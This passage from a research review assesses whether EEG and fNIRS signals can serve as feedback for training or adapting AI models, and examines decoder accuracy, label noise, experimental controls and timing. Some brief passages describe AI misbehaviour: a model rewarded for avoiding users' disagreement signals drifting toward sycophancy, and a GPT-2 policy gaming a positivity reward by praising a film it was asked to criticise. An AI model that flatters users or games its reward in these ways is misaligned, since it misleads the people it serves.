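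Software classified each response and made jumps in the preferred directions more likely. On a small grid, the cursor needed an average of 13 jumps to reach the target, compared with 27 when it moved at random and 10 in a simulation with perfect feedback. The participants didn't know that they were influencing the cursor. But unlike people in a conversation, they all had the same known goal, so an unexpected jump was also a bad one.

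Reading a word produces electrical responses in the brain. The N400, a dip in voltage about 400 milliseconds after the word appears, tends to be larger when the word fits its context poorly. The P600, a later rise in voltage, often appears when a reader has to reconsider a sentence. Neuroscientists associate two earlier responses, the N100 and P200, with attention.

Brain signals can show when a reader notices an error, but they are less useful when she misses it. In *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents*, Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) showed 27 people photographs followed by AI-generated descriptions, half of which contained a false detail. The participants judged about 84% of the descriptions correctly. Their N100 and P200 responses were stronger for false words they spotted than for true words or false words they missed. Zhu and colleagues could also use EEG to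 predict whether a description contained an error, but less effectively when the reader had been fooled. Brain signals therefore don't solve the problem that crowd workers had with persuasive misconceptions, because a reader who believes a false claim provides little evidence against it in her brain activity or her answers.

### Factual errors and moral opinions in text

Gherman and Zander analysed recordings from 13 of the 18 students who took part at a German university. They excluded four people because of noisy eye-tracking data and one for not fully following an instruction. Each participant read 160 true or false statements about familiar facts. In a separate task, they watched short news videos about immigration, racism, gender equality and LGBTQ rights, then read 160 opinions about them. The researchers had used questionnaires to select people with similar social views, so they could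 predict which opinions the participants would accept. They decoded all the recordings after the sessions. Random guessing would be right about half the time.

| What the decoder had to distinguish | Calibration accuracy | Held-out accuracy | Held-out accuracy, brain sources only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral and neutral words | 78% | 76% | 74% |
| Moral agreement and disagreement | 49% | 52% | 52% |
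| True and false statements | 66% | 62% | 59% |

The result for factual errors is real but weak. In the calibration data, the decoder beat the chance threshold for 12 of the 13 participants. That threshold is roughly 57% for this number of statements, which allows for lucky guessing. The group's average accuracy on held-out data was also clearly above 50%, but each person was tested on only about 30 statements, too few to say much about any individual. Accuracy fell slightly when the researchers removed signals from the eyes, muscles and other sources outside the brain, so these may have contributed to the result.

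The test was also easier than ordinary reading. The facts were obvious, and the researchers discarded trials in which a person didn't give the expected answer. Each word stayed on the screen for at least 0.8 seconds. With normal text, a system would need an eye tracker to match each brain response to the word that caused it. Gherman and Zander found no N400 for the false statements, only a later rise that resembled a P600, perhaps because none of the participants was a native English speaker.

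The higher accuracy for moral words is hard to interpret. These words came at the end of a statement, after a short pause, while the neutral words came from within the statements. They also carried more emotion and more of the statement's meaning, and a decoder could have used any of these differences.

The decoder did no better than chance at distinguishing agreement from disagreement, which is a fairer test because both kinds of word appeared in the same position. This failure matters more for alignment than the success with factual errors, because an opinion about a moral statement is closer to a preference label than a reaction to a kitten being called a puppy. Both researchers worked for the company Zander Laboratories, so independent replication is especially desirable.

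### Speaking with an AI

In *Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI*, Mihić Zidar, Klug and colleagues (2026) tried to apply decoders from laboratory tasks to conversation. Their pilot had only four participants, all men. Two took part in a test of mental workload and two in a test of agreement. Five of the six authors list the company Auryal as an affiliation.

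To train a workload decoder, the researchers recorded the two participants as they alternated between mental subtraction and relaxation. The decoder distinguished the two states with 67.8% accuracy for one man and 81.0% for the other, against a chance threshold of 54.1%. For agreement, the participants watched a cursor jump towards or away from a target. Accuracy was 67.4% and 64.1%, against a threshold of 56.2%. These results are for the calibration tasks, not the conversations that followed.

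In the workload conversation, a voice model ran a spelling bee whose words became harder over ten rounds, from "book" to "antidisestablishmentarianism". Estimated workload rose significantly for one participant. For the other, it peaked around the seventh round and then fell, and the overall trend was not significant. Mihić Zidar and colleagues suggest that this participant may have disengaged when the words became too difficult. Because the words got harder over time, tiredness could also explain part of a rising trend.

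The agreement decoder did not clearly transfer to conversation. An AI agent presented sentences that ended in a likely, less likely or very unlikely word. The decoder's output fluctuated throughout the conversation and showed no clear response to these words, so the team did not analyse it statistically. The output had also fluctuated when they ran the decoder continuously on its own calibration data. They had trained it on a fraction of a second after each cursor jump, whereas a conversation has few events with such exact timing. The team simulated continuous use of both decoders by running them on the recordings afterwards, not live.

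### Watching robots and games

Santaniello and colleagues recorded fNIRS signals from 25 people aged 19 to 27 as they watched or controlled a robot arm, a lunar lander and a Flappy Bird game. Software labelled each stretch of play as optimal, suboptimal or worst-case, and the researchers trained decoders to predict these labels from the recordings. They measured success with the F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of real cases that the decoder detects. The average score was 67% for two levels of performance, compared with 50% for random guessing, and 46% for three levels, compared with 33%.

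These averages come from people whose other recordings had helped train the decoder. For new people, the average across the six combinations of task and role was about 49% for two levels and 29% for three, no better than guessing. Calibrating the decoder with about a fifth of a new person's data raised the averages to roughly 55% and 41%.

Even the 67% may be too high. The data windows were generally five to seven seconds long and started only one or two seconds apart, so neighbouring windows shared most of their content. Santaniello and colleagues do not report whether they kept neighbouring windows together when they split the data into training and test sets. If they didn't, the test set could have contained near copies of the training examples. The labels also describe the agent's performance rather than the viewer's opinion of it, and some participants called watching the games boring.

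Kim (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, used error-related potentials to train a simulated robot arm. The EEG came from an older public dataset of twelve people who had watched a robot make mistakes. For each person, a decoder trained on the others' data estimated the probability p that the person had perceived an error, and the training algorithm added 1 − p to the reward. Decoder accuracy was mostly between 70% and 90%. Late in training, the arm succeeded in 39% of attempts, compared with 54% with a detailed engineered reward. It never succeeded with a sparse reward, which covered only success and collisions.

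Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, trained the arm for longer and varied the weight of the brain signal, α:

reward = task reward + α(0.5 − p)

If p is 0.7 and α is 0.3, the brain signal subtracts 0.06 from the reward. At this weight, the arm succeeded in 37% of attempts, compared with 22% without the brain signal. At α = 0.5, the arm had the fewest collisions but succeeded in 14% of attempts, apparently because it had become too cautious. Results varied widely, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

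Nobody was watching the simulated arm in either experiment. Kim and colleagues streamed previously recorded EEG segments in sequence, but they don't explain how they matched each segment to what the arm had just done. Without such matching, the brain-based reward would be unrelated to the arm's behaviour. The experiments give some evidence that a learning algorithm can use an imperfect reward, but they don't show that a live observer's brain signals can train a robot.

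### What a noisy label costs

The cost of decoder errors is easy to calculate if the errors are random. Suppose a decoder has to identify which of two replies a reader preferred, and both answers are equally common. If a is its accuracy, the information in each label, measured in bits, is

information = 1 + a log₂ a + (1 − a) log₂(1 − a)

A label with 66% accuracy carries only about 0.075 bits of information, compared with one bit for a perfect label and none for a coin toss.

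The errors also make a real preference look smaller. If q is the share of readers who prefer reply A, the share of labels that favour A will be

observed share = ½ + (2a − 1)(q − ½)

Suppose 55% of readers prefer the sympathetic reply. Labels with 66% accuracy would show only 51.6% preferring it, shrinking the margin above an even split from 5 points to 1.6. Random variation in an average falls with the square root of the number of labels. When the true preference is near even, developers therefore need about 1/(2a − 1)² times as many labels of accuracy a to measure it as precisely as they could with perfectly accurate labels.

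The table shows the results of this calculation for accuracies from the experiments. Only the mouse-and-gaze classifier predicted preferences, so the other rows show what the result would be if a decoder predicted preferences with the same accuracy.

| Accuracy | Where the figure comes from | Bits per label | Observed share if 55% prefer A | Labels needed, relative to error-free ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
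| 100% | Error-free labels | 1 | 55.0% | 1 |
| 81% | Workload, better of two participants | 0.30 | 53.1% | 2.6 |
| 66% | Factual errors, calibration data | 0.075 | 51.6% | 9.8 |
| 64% | Mouse and gaze | 0.057 | 51.4% | 12.8 |
| 62% | Factual errors, held-out data | 0.042 | 51.2% | 17.4 |

If 400 error-free labels were enough to establish the 55% majority, a decoder with 66% accuracy would need about 3,900 and one with 62% about 6,900. The small drop in accuracy from calibration to held-out data therefore nearly doubles the number of labels needed. Needing that many might still be acceptable if a sensor could collect them while people read normally.

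### Errors that more data won't remove

Unlike random errors, real decoder errors depend on the text and the person, so more labels can reinforce a mistake, as they do with a biased judge model. Suppose one reply contains a surprising but true fact and another contains a smooth falsehood. A decoder reports an error in 45% of readings of the true reply and 35% of readings of the false one. With ten readings of each, either reply could look better, but with ten thousand, the false one almost certainly would. This kind of mistake is plausible because Zhu and colleagues found that falsehoods that fooled readers produced weaker responses.

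Differences in how accurately people's signals can be decoded also distort the average. Suppose two groups of readers are the same size, and 60% of the first prefer sympathy while 60% of the second prefer CV tips, so readers overall are evenly split. If the decoder is 81% accurate for the first group and 62% accurate for the second, 51.9% of the labels will favour sympathy. A model trained on those labels would lean towards the preferences of the people whose signals are easier to decode.

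Developers could correct for these errors if they knew how often the decoder was wrong for each group and each kind of text. To find out, they would have to ask people from every group for explicit judgments of many kinds of reply. Calibrating the decoder for each person helps with individual differences, but it doesn't remove errors that the decoder makes for nearly everyone who reads a particular text.

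### Surprise, effort and disagreement

Even with a perfect decoder of mental states, developers would still have to decide how each state relates to the quality of the reply. Surprise, for example, is a poor guide to quality. To produce low agreement, Mihić Zidar and colleagues used sentences such as "While eating the soup, Ariel could taste the mold." The ending is unexpected, but the sentence is fine. The job applicant might likewise be surprised to learn that she can ask to be considered for another role, and this could be the most useful part of the reply.

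Measured effort is just as ambiguous. A good explanation of a difficult subject may require more concentration than a vague one, and low effort may mean that the reader has stopped trying. Long reading times are ambiguous too, since a reader may linger over a paragraph because she likes it or because she can't understand it.

Readers can also disagree with a good answer. In *Event-related potentials reveal incongruent behavior of autonomous vehicles*, participants chose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident, then saw what an AI had supposedly decided. A brain response to a mismatch would show that the AI's choice differed from the participant's, but not that it was worse. Training a language model to avoid triggering this brain response would discourage it from correcting users' false beliefs and so encourage sycophancy.

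Training a decoder on stated satisfaction, as Zhang and colleagues did, reduces this problem. But the decoder may still rely on signs of surprise or effort that happened to accompany dissatisfaction during calibration, and then misread the reaction to a reply that is surprising or demanding for good reasons.

Gherman and Zander propose that if a decoder detected confusion and high effort while an eye tracker showed the user reading about quantum entanglement, the chatbot could offer a simpler explanation of that topic. The system would have to detect confusion reliably, but it wouldn't have to decide whether the original explanation was bad.

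## Has brain feedback improved a generative model's output?

Generative models have produced better output in experiments that used brain signals, but none of those experiments clearly shows that the signals caused the improvement. A decoder that beats chance isn't enough to show this, because a system that combines an EEG recording with a language model also has the text the person was reading, and often gets extra attempts or a different prompt. Any of these could improve the output on its own.

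### What a model can do with random noise

Attempts to turn EEG directly into text show why studies of brain feedback need careful controls. *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?* (Jo, Yang and colleagues, 2024) retested one such system on ZuCo, a public collection of EEG and eye-tracking recordings from people reading film reviews and Wikipedia sentences. For each word, the system received 840 numbers describing the EEG in eight frequency bands while the reader looked at that word. It then used a pretrained language model to try to reproduce the sentence.

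Jo and colleagues also trained and tested the system with random numbers in place of EEG. One of the language models, BART, did about equally well either way. It scored 13.7% with EEG and 14.2% with random numbers on BLEU-1, which measures the share of generated words that also occur in the correct sentence. Its output had little to do with what people had read. Given the EEG recorded for a lukewarm film review, it produced a sentence about a man's election to the US House of Representatives.

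Earlier evaluations missed the problem because they used teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct previous word before each prediction. This raised BART's scores to 39.3% with EEG and 39.7% with noise, since a language model given the start of a sentence can often predict the next word. Without teacher forcing, another model, T5, scored about one point higher with EEG than with noise, but Jo and colleagues gave no margin of error. According to *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (2026), several leading systems still rely on teacher forcing because their output is otherwise too poor to assess.

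Decoding feedback is easier than decoding language, because the decoder has to produce a single score instead of a sentence. But a decoder that also receives the reply's text can fail in the same way, by predicting the preference from the words without using the recording. Several controls help rule this out.

| Control | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| The same decoder with the text or image alone | The content already reveals which output people prefer |
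| Random noise in place of the recording | The model is relying on its knowledge of language |
| Real recordings paired with the wrong outputs | The decoder is using general properties of EEG, such as one person's habitual blinking |
| People whose data played no part in training | The decoder works only for people it already knows |
| The same system with random or fixed feedback | Extra attempts or a different prompt improved the output |

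*A Survey on Bridging EEG Signals and Generative AI* (2025) lists further advice from a later study by Jo and colleagues. They recommended using noise with the same dimensions as the EEG, evaluating without teacher forcing, and reporting confidence intervals and effect sizes.

A brain signal could outperform a noise control and still add nothing useful. Feeding a decoder hundreds of meaningless numbers can make it worse than it would be with the text alone, because it learns accidental patterns in them.

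### Training a language model on decoded film reviews

Harada and Oseki (2025), in *Cognitive Feedback*, trained a language model on preference labels that they had partly decoded from EEG, which they believe no one had done before. They used existing recordings from a part of the ZuCo dataset in which 12 people read about 400 sentences from film reviews, one at a time, and tried to judge the sentiment of each.

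Harada and Oseki first had to turn single sentences into comparisons. An existing collection of sentiment ratings classed 140 of the sentences as positive, 137 as neutral and 123 as negative. The researchers paired positive sentences with neutral or negative ones and counted the positive sentence as preferred, so "preferred" meant "more positive". A reader who enjoyed a witty attack on a bad film would still be counted as preferring the bland praise it was paired with.

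For the decoder, they turned Llama-3-8B into a reward model that received the text and each word's EEG features, a setup earlier researchers had used with eye-tracking data. They used tenfold cross-validation, scoring each sentence with a version that had not trained on it, and obtained 3,640 labelled pairs. They also trained versions without EEG and versions with random noise, and repeated the whole test with a second version of Llama.

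| Decoder's input | Accuracy, Llama-3-8B | Accuracy, Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 79.3% | 79.1% |
| Text and EEG | 82.9% | 81.6% |
| Text and noise | 75.4% | 77.4% |

Compared with text alone, EEG improved accuracy by 3.6 percentage points with the first decoder and 2.5 with the second, and both gains were statistically significant. With the first decoder, the gap between EEG and noise was about twice as large, at 7.5 points, but more than half of that gap arose because noise lowered accuracy, so the comparison with text alone is the fairer measure of what EEG adds.

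This is the best evidence so far that a brain recording can improve a preference label, although the source of the improvement is uncertain. The readers were trying to judge sentiment, so the EEG may reflect that deliberate judgment more than a spontaneous reaction. Eye movements may also have contributed, because the software extracted EEG features according to how long a reader looked at each word. Harada and Oseki didn't test recordings paired with the wrong sentences. They also split the data by sentence rather than by reader, so the result doesn't show that the decoder would work for a new reader.

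GPT-2-large, a small model from 2019 with 774 million parameters, was then trained on the decoded labels with DPO. Every training example had the same prompt, "movie review:". In the tests, the model continued either that prompt or the first ten words of a neutral or negative review. GPT-4o then compared its reviews with those of other models and chose the more positive one, with ties allowed.

The trained policy wrote more positive reviews than the original GPT-2-large, and its reviews became more positive with more training pairs. It did about as well as policies trained on human labels or on labels from the text-only decoder, and perhaps slightly better. Harada and Oseki conclude that EEG could be a less burdensome alternative to explicit labels.

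The comparison with human labels is too small to support much of that conclusion. ZuCo contains human ratings on a five-point scale for only 47 of the sentences, from which the researchers made 506 pairs. (Their breakdown of 22 positive, 6 neutral and 17 negative sentences adds up to 45, not 47.) Each positive sentence appears in 23 pairs, so the pairs provide much less information than 506 independent pairs would.

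The alternatives also provided very similar training data. If the decoders were as accurate on these 506 pairs as on the whole dataset, the EEG version labelled about 419 of them correctly, the text-only version 401 and the noise version 382. The 18-label difference between the EEG and text-only versions would be unlikely to produce a visible difference between policies. Even the noise version's labels would probably have made GPT-2 more positive, since three-quarters of them favoured more positive text, but the researchers didn't train a policy on them.

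The text-only decoder wasn't a strong baseline either. Harada and Oseki call its labels "AI feedback", but they didn't use a capable general-purpose model to label the pairs, even though they used GPT-4o to evaluate the finished policies. Such a model could probably have identified positive film reviews more accurately than the decoder did, with or without EEG.

The decoder also had to be trained on explicit labels before it could replace any. In the proposed method, developers would train it on a small labelled set and then use it on a much larger set of recordings, whereas the experiment used labels for about 360 sentences to predict those of the remaining 40. No one yet knows how few labels would be enough.

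Finally, a model can become more positive without becoming better. One test prompt came from a negative review that asked whether anyone needed a 77-minute film to learn an obvious lesson. The trained policy replied "Absolutely!" and praised the film. It had learned what the labels rewarded, but the reply would have been useless to someone who wanted help finishing the review. Harada and Oseki acknowledge that they tested only this one task and that the method may not work for more open-ended ones.

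### EEG while people compare answers

*VLFEEDBACK-EEG* (2026) is closer to ordinary preference labelling. Researchers recorded EEG from 21 participants as they compared pairs of answers from vision-language models, which respond to images as well as text. This is the first dataset to combine EEG with preference labels for such models. The recordings contained some information about the participants' preferences and were more closely related to human labels than to an AI model's labels for the same material.

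Real EEG consistently predicted preferences better than noise did, but combining it with pretrained reward models worked no better than using the reward models alone. The reward models may already have captured most of what the EEG could reveal, or the signal may have been too weak to correct their mistakes.

This result makes the gain in *Cognitive Feedback* look less general. Adding EEG helped a sentiment decoder trained on a few hundred sentences, but it didn't help reward models trained on large sets of preferences, which are the kind a developer would normally have. The VLFEEDBACK-EEG dataset is public, so other researchers can look for better ways to combine the two sources. The study didn't use EEG to train a generative model.

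### A reward for relaxing music

In *Brainwave Entrainment via Generative Audio Models*, Neupane, Maharjan and colleagues in Nepal and Japan trained MusicGen, which generates music from text descriptions, on a reward derived from EEG. They wanted it to produce more relaxing music, and they tested whether people's brains responded differently to the result. They measured relaxation by alpha waves, a rhythm of about 8 to 13 cycles a second that is stronger when people are awake but at rest.

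Forty-nine people wore a headband with a single EEG channel, first with their eyes closed in silence and then while listening to music. The experiment used 43 tracks. The reward for each session was the relative change in alpha power:

reward = (alpha power during music − alpha power at rest) / alpha power at rest

For example, if alpha power fell from 100 units at rest to 80 during the music, the reward was −0.2. The researchers cut each track into seven-second clips, gave every clip the reward for the whole session, and trained a reward model to predict which of two clips had the higher reward. They then used reinforcement learning to adjust a small number of added parameters in MusicGen.

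During training, the reward model's score for the generated music rose from about −3 to 9, but when people listened to the music, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.381). Alpha power fell below the resting level with both versions of MusicGen, though somewhat less with the trained version. The study was small and could have missed a modest benefit.

The gap between the predicted and measured results shows why a rising reward isn't evidence that brain feedback works. The policy learned to score well on a reward model that had little to learn from. All the clips from a track shared one reward, so there were only 43 different values, and each depended on the listener and the setting (a classroom, office or home) as well as the music. The reward model fitted its training data much better than its validation data, which Neupane and colleagues attribute mainly to the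 small number of distinct rewards.

Like surprise or effort, alpha power differs from preference, since someone may relax because the music is dull. Neupane and colleagues chose it as a goal in its own right, which is reasonable for music meant to calm people.

### Better feedback or more attempts?

Zhang and colleagues report the largest improvements in output. In their image system, a vision-language model rewrites the prompt up to five times, whenever the decoder detects dissatisfaction. Their best decoder was 80.7% accurate, compared with 50% for random guessing, and it did better than chance for all ten participants.

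That accuracy was measured on clear reactions. Each participant completed 130 trials, rating the picture twice in each. The researchers excluded trials in which the two ratings disagreed, because an undecided viewer might not produce a distinct brain response. They then kept at most 50 satisfied and 50 unsatisfied trials from each person. In use, the system would also have to handle pictures that a viewer finds merely acceptable.

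In a test of the complete system, five people judged pictures from seven image generators. With every generator, they were satisfied more often with the final picture than with the first. The loop also improved the average human rating and four automatic measures of quality. For Doubao Seedream 4.0, the share of satisfactory pictures rose from 58% to 95%, although the average rating rose only from 4.13 to 4.23 out of 5.

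These comparisons don't isolate the contribution of the brain signal. Between the first picture and the final one, a model criticized and rewrote the prompt, and a decoder was meant to stop the process at a picture the viewer liked. Rewriting alone could improve the pictures even if the system stopped at random.

A calculation can estimate how much the decoder could contribute by itself. It assumes that rewriting has no effect, so every new picture has the same chance of satisfying the viewer as the first one, and that the decoder is right 80.7% of the time about both good and bad pictures. The decoder's mistakes would sometimes end the process too early or throw away a good picture, while a viewer who pressed a button would make no such mistakes. The first two columns of the table give the reported results, and the last two give the expected success rates with the decoder and with a button.

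| Image generator | First picture | Loop with EEG | Decoder only, calculated | Button only, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 3% | 28% | 10% | 18% |
| Wan2.2 | 33% | 65% | 65% | 91% |
| GPT-4o Image | 65% | 92% | 88% | over 99% |
| Doubao Seedream 4.0 | 58% | 95% | 85% | over 99% |

With Stable Diffusion XL, rewriting must have helped, because even perfect feedback would have raised the success rate only to 18%. With Wan2.2, the decoder could account for the whole improvement, but so could rewriting if 65% of the pictures made from rewritten prompts were satisfactory. The calculation also probably overstates the decoder's usefulness, because a generator that has failed once at a difficult prompt is likely to fail again.

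The EEG signal triggers the rewrite, but the rewriting model never receives it, so the model would find the same defects if a random number had triggered the rewrite. Quality could therefore rise steadily over five rounds without guidance from the signal. Zhang and colleagues argue instead that the signal must be guiding the improvement because quality rose steadily rather than varying at random.

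The appendix doesn't resolve the question. It describes the equipment, settings and differences between participants, but it includes no run with random stopping, a fixed number of rewrites or a button. It also includes no run in which the vision-language model determines when the picture is good enough, which would be the most practical alternative. One passage gives the success rate of the strongest generators as around 70–75%, which doesn't match the main results for either the first or the final pictures.

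Another problem is that the decoder depends on the button press. Zhang and colleagues trained and tested it on the EEG from 2.3 to 0.3 seconds before each participant pressed a button to rate the picture. Accuracy was highest between two seconds and one second before the press, which is some evidence that the decoder wasn't just detecting the hand movement. But software needs the time of the press to find this stretch of the recording.

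A user who can press one button to mark the moment can probably press one of two buttons to say whether she likes the picture, which would be more accurate than the decoder. But the intended users, such as people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), may be unable to press a button. The software would then need another reference point, such as the moment the picture appears. Zhang and colleagues don't report the decoder's accuracy with that timing, although they could probably calculate it from their recordings.

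Calibration is also harder for these users. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the decoder's performance is still limited without data from its user. Their participants provided those data by rating more than a hundred pictures by hand. Someone with a severe motor impairment would need another way to rate them, and might produce different brain signals from the healthy young adults in the study.

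### Chatbots that respond to the user's state

Other systems pass an estimate of the user's mental state to a chatbot and leave the language model to decide how to respond. Baradari, Kosmyna and colleagues (2025), in *NeuroChat*, built a tutor of this kind with GPT-4 Turbo and a consumer EEG headband. Software calculated an engagement score from the strength of three brain rhythms:

engagement = beta / (alpha + theta)

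Beta waves, the fastest of the three, tend to accompany active thinking, while stronger alpha and theta waves tend to accompany rest or drowsiness. Before the lesson, each participant spent two minutes relaxing and two minutes on a demanding word task, which set the low end (0) and high end (1) of her personal scale. For example, if her raw score was 0.4 while relaxing and 1.2 during the task, a raw score of 0.8 during the lesson became 0.5. The software averaged her score over the 15 seconds before she began typing and added the average to her next message, where she couldn't see it.

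The system prompt instructed GPT-4 Turbo to vary the depth, format and style of its answers according to this score. An early version said to optimize for engagement, which made the answers too casual and upbeat. Baradari and colleagues got more suitable teaching when they described the score as a sign of mental effort instead. How the prompt explains the score can evidently change the model's behaviour a great deal.

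Participants spent 20 minutes with NeuroChat and 20 minutes with an ordinary GPT tutor, learning about *Tyrannosaurus rex* with one and the Taiping Rebellion with the other. The researchers varied the order and analysed data from 24 people. EEG engagement was about a fifth of a standard deviation higher with NeuroChat, but in the simplest analysis the difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.063). Participants had not expected a quiz after the first lesson, and many said they approached the second lesson differently. When the researchers adjusted for lesson order, the difference became significant (p = 0.029). They chose this adjustment partly because of what participants said in the interviews, so the adjusted result is weaker evidence than one from an analysis planned beforehand.

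Participants didn't learn measurably more with NeuroChat than with the ordinary tutor. They scored 61.0% and 60.7% on the quiz, and their essays averaged 18.3 and 17.7 points, respectively. Fourteen of the 24 described NeuroChat as more lifelike, creative or engaging. Others preferred the ordinary tutor's compact, textbook-like answers, and some were annoyed when NeuroChat replied to their questions with questions.

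Even the gain in engagement may not have come from the EEG feedback. The two tutors had different system prompts, and NeuroChat's prompt encouraged it to ask questions and use analogies, so a chatbot with that prompt and no headband might have been just as engaging. A better control would use the same prompt with a random engagement score or one recorded from someone else. Baradari and colleagues also point out that engagement can rise when a learner is confused or frustrated. The headband also picks up muscle tension, so a livelier conversation could alter the reading by changing the learner's facial expressions.

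*Toward Emotion-Aware AI Agents*, from Delft University of Technology, used a more closely matched control. It describes EmotivChat, which tracks users' emotional responses with EEG and changes its prompting strategy between rounds. Two experiments compared EmotivChat with a version that didn't adapt but was otherwise as similar as possible. When 31 people created images with the system, the adaptive version improved their sense of teamwork and helped them work through the rounds more efficiently. When 29 people used it to develop ideas in text, they felt the collaboration was better, but the ideas changed little.

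EmotivChat therefore offers better evidence than NeuroChat that adapting to EEG can improve the experience of working with a model, but little evidence that it improves the text. It would still be useful to compare it with a matched system that adapts to random readings, because users may enjoy a chatbot that varies its approach whether or not the changes track their EEG.

Developers of therapy chatbots have proposed combining brain signals with text cues, which could help when a client's words and feelings don't match. *Towards an Empathetic and Meta-Cognitive Digital Therapy Framework* (2025) describes an early design that represents the client's state by the sentiment of her messages, her EEG, her heart-rate variability and her skin conductance. A planner trained with reinforcement learning uses these to choose whether to ask a question, reflect a feeling or suggest another way of seeing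 the situation. A language model then writes the reply, and a critic accepts it, requests another or escalates the case.

*Building Emotional Intelligence into Digital Therapy AI Agents through Neurofeedback* (Nallaperuma-Herzberg, Balse and colleagues, 2026) presents a related system for cognitive behavioural therapy, a treatment that helps people change unhelpful patterns of thinking and behaviour. The paper reports that the system scored better than standard chatbots on established measures of psychotherapy in preliminary studies. But besides brain signals, the system adds a planner and a component that monitors and revises the replies. To find out whether the brain signals help, researchers would have to compare the full system with a version that uses only text but is otherwise identical.

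## How fast does each signal arrive, and what changes in response?

Brain sensors can register a reaction within a second, but in experiments so far that speed has rarely led to a quick or precise change in a model's output. Speed is still one of the main arguments for using these sensors. *Towards neuroadaptive chatbots* objects that annotators judge only complete replies, so the model gets no guidance while generating them, and suggests that brain signals could provide denser feedback in real time.

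This advantage is usually called temporal resolution, but that term covers four different quantities. The sampling rate is how often the equipment takes a reading. The window is the length of signal used for each estimate. The span is the stretch of output that the estimate describes, such as a word, a reply or a conversation. The delay is the time until the system changes its behavior.

A system can be fast by one measure and very slow by another. Harada and Oseki used EEG recordings detailed enough to link brain activity to single words, but the recordings came out in 2018 and the language model trained on them came out in 2025, about seven years later.

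The table compares the four quantities in studies of each source. The human figures come from *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023), in which workers compared four answers to each question. People and judge models give separate judgments instead of a continuous signal, so for them the second column shows when a judgment arrives.

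| Source and study | Sampling rate | Window | Span | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human preferences, Wu and colleagues | One set of choices per question | About 6 minutes | A whole answer | Until reward-model and policy training finish |
| AI labels, Lee and colleagues | One label per pair | Both replies, read in both orders | A whole reply | Until reward-model and policy training finish |
| Text cues, Wang and colleagues (simulated users) | One message per turn | Up to ten turns | A whole conversation | Until the next weight update |
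| EEG, Zhang and colleagues | 1,000 per second | 2 seconds | One picture | Until the next picture |
| EEG, *Towards neuroadaptive chatbots* | 500 per second | 0.6 seconds | One word | No change, offline analysis |
| fNIRS, Santaniello and colleagues | 5.2 per second | 5–7 seconds | The agent's behaviour at the end of the window | No change, offline analysis |

The sampling rate is the least informative of the four, because sampling a slow signal more often does not speed it up. Santaniello and colleagues had about five fNIRS readings a second but filtered out fluctuations faster than one cycle every five seconds, because the blood response is slow.

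### Reading at four words a second

Suppose the job applicant reads at a steady four words a second, so each word takes 0.25 seconds. The decoder in *Towards neuroadaptive chatbots* used the EEG from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after a word appeared. She would spend most of that window reading the next two words, so the recording would also include her brain's early responses to them.

If an fNIRS response peaks five seconds after a word, the reader has read 20 more words by then. For example, a reply might say, "Everything happens for a reason. Here's a short note you could send: 'Thank you for considering me. Could you tell me what my application was missing?'" If "reason" annoys the reader, her blood response peaks as she reaches "was", near the end of a note she may like. Software that matched the peak to the words she was then reading would count her annoyance against the note.

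Shifting the recording back by five seconds would help, but the lag varies between about five and seven seconds, and a reader covers eight words in that two-second difference. The labels can add another mismatch. Santaniello and colleagues labelled each window by what the agent was doing at its end, before most of the blood response to that moment had appeared. This mattered less in their experiment than it would in reading, because an agent that began to fail while people watched kept failing until the episode ended.

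Researchers avoid much of the problem with EEG by slowing the text down. In *Decoding moral judgement from text*, a pilot for their later study, Gherman and Zander (2024) showed each ordinary word for at least 0.7 seconds, with more time for longer words, and the last word of each statement for 1.5 seconds. The word "must" stayed up for 0.76 seconds, about three times as long as it would at four words a second. This let them analyse a full second of EEG after the last word without another word interfering.

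In the pilot, accuracy at telling moral agreement from disagreement was 50% with a 0.3-second window and 57% with a 0.6-second window. The difference may be luck, because only one of the three participants beat the chance threshold, and only with the longer window. If longer windows do help, they also make the matching problem worse, because more words fall inside each one.

### Matching a reaction to a word

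Readers skip words, linger and go back, so the time since a reply appeared doesn't show which word someone is reading. An eye tracker records when the eyes land on each word, and software can line up the EEG with that moment. Averaging these aligned recordings gives a fixation-related potential. *Co-registration of eye movements and neuroimaging for studying contextual predictions* contrasts this method with showing words one at a time, where the computer controls when each word appears.

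Eye tracking only partly solves the problem of matching a brain response to the word that caused it. In *Decision-making in information seeking on texts*, people read freely and decided when to stop. The brain response to a word that didn't fit appeared two fixations later, when the reader was looking at something else. The researchers describe separating these overlapping responses as the method's major challenge, and a mathematical technique for doing so as only a partial solution.

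Readers also begin to process a word before they look straight at it. Researchers study this preview effect by changing what is visible to the side of the current word, and *An early effect of the parafoveal preview on post-saccadic processing* explains that combining eye tracking with EEG helps them measure it. For a feedback system, this means that a reaction to a word can start early as well as finish late.

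*Co‐Registered Eye‐Movements and Brain Potentials Reveal Multiple Effects of Context* notes that studies of natural reading have repeatedly found the N400, but very few have looked systematically at the response that follows it. Gherman and Zander saw this later response after false statements, so their decoder may not transfer easily to ordinary text.

Even perfect matching would show only where a reader noticed a problem, and the problem itself may lie elsewhere. In "A baby cat is called a puppy", the reader's response follows "puppy", but changing "cat" to "dog" would also correct the sentence. Omissions are even harder to locate because no word in the reply is wrong. If the reply doesn't ask what was missing from the application, the applicant may notice only at the end.

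### When a precise signal becomes one label

Several systems record finely timed signals and then reduce them to a single judgment. Harada and Oseki had EEG features for every word but produced only one preference label per pair of sentences. DPO applied that label to each sentence as a whole, so the policy received no information about which word had prompted a reaction.

Zhang and colleagues took 1,000 readings a second from each of 64 electrodes. A two-second window contains 128,000 readings, which their decoder reduced to "satisfied" or "not satisfied". This is reasonable for their system because it only has to decide whether to try another picture.

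Recording feedback in finer detail helps training only if the training method can use that detail. Every feedback source raises the problem of credit assignment, which is deciding how much each part of an output contributed to its reward.

### Credit for sentences, words and turns

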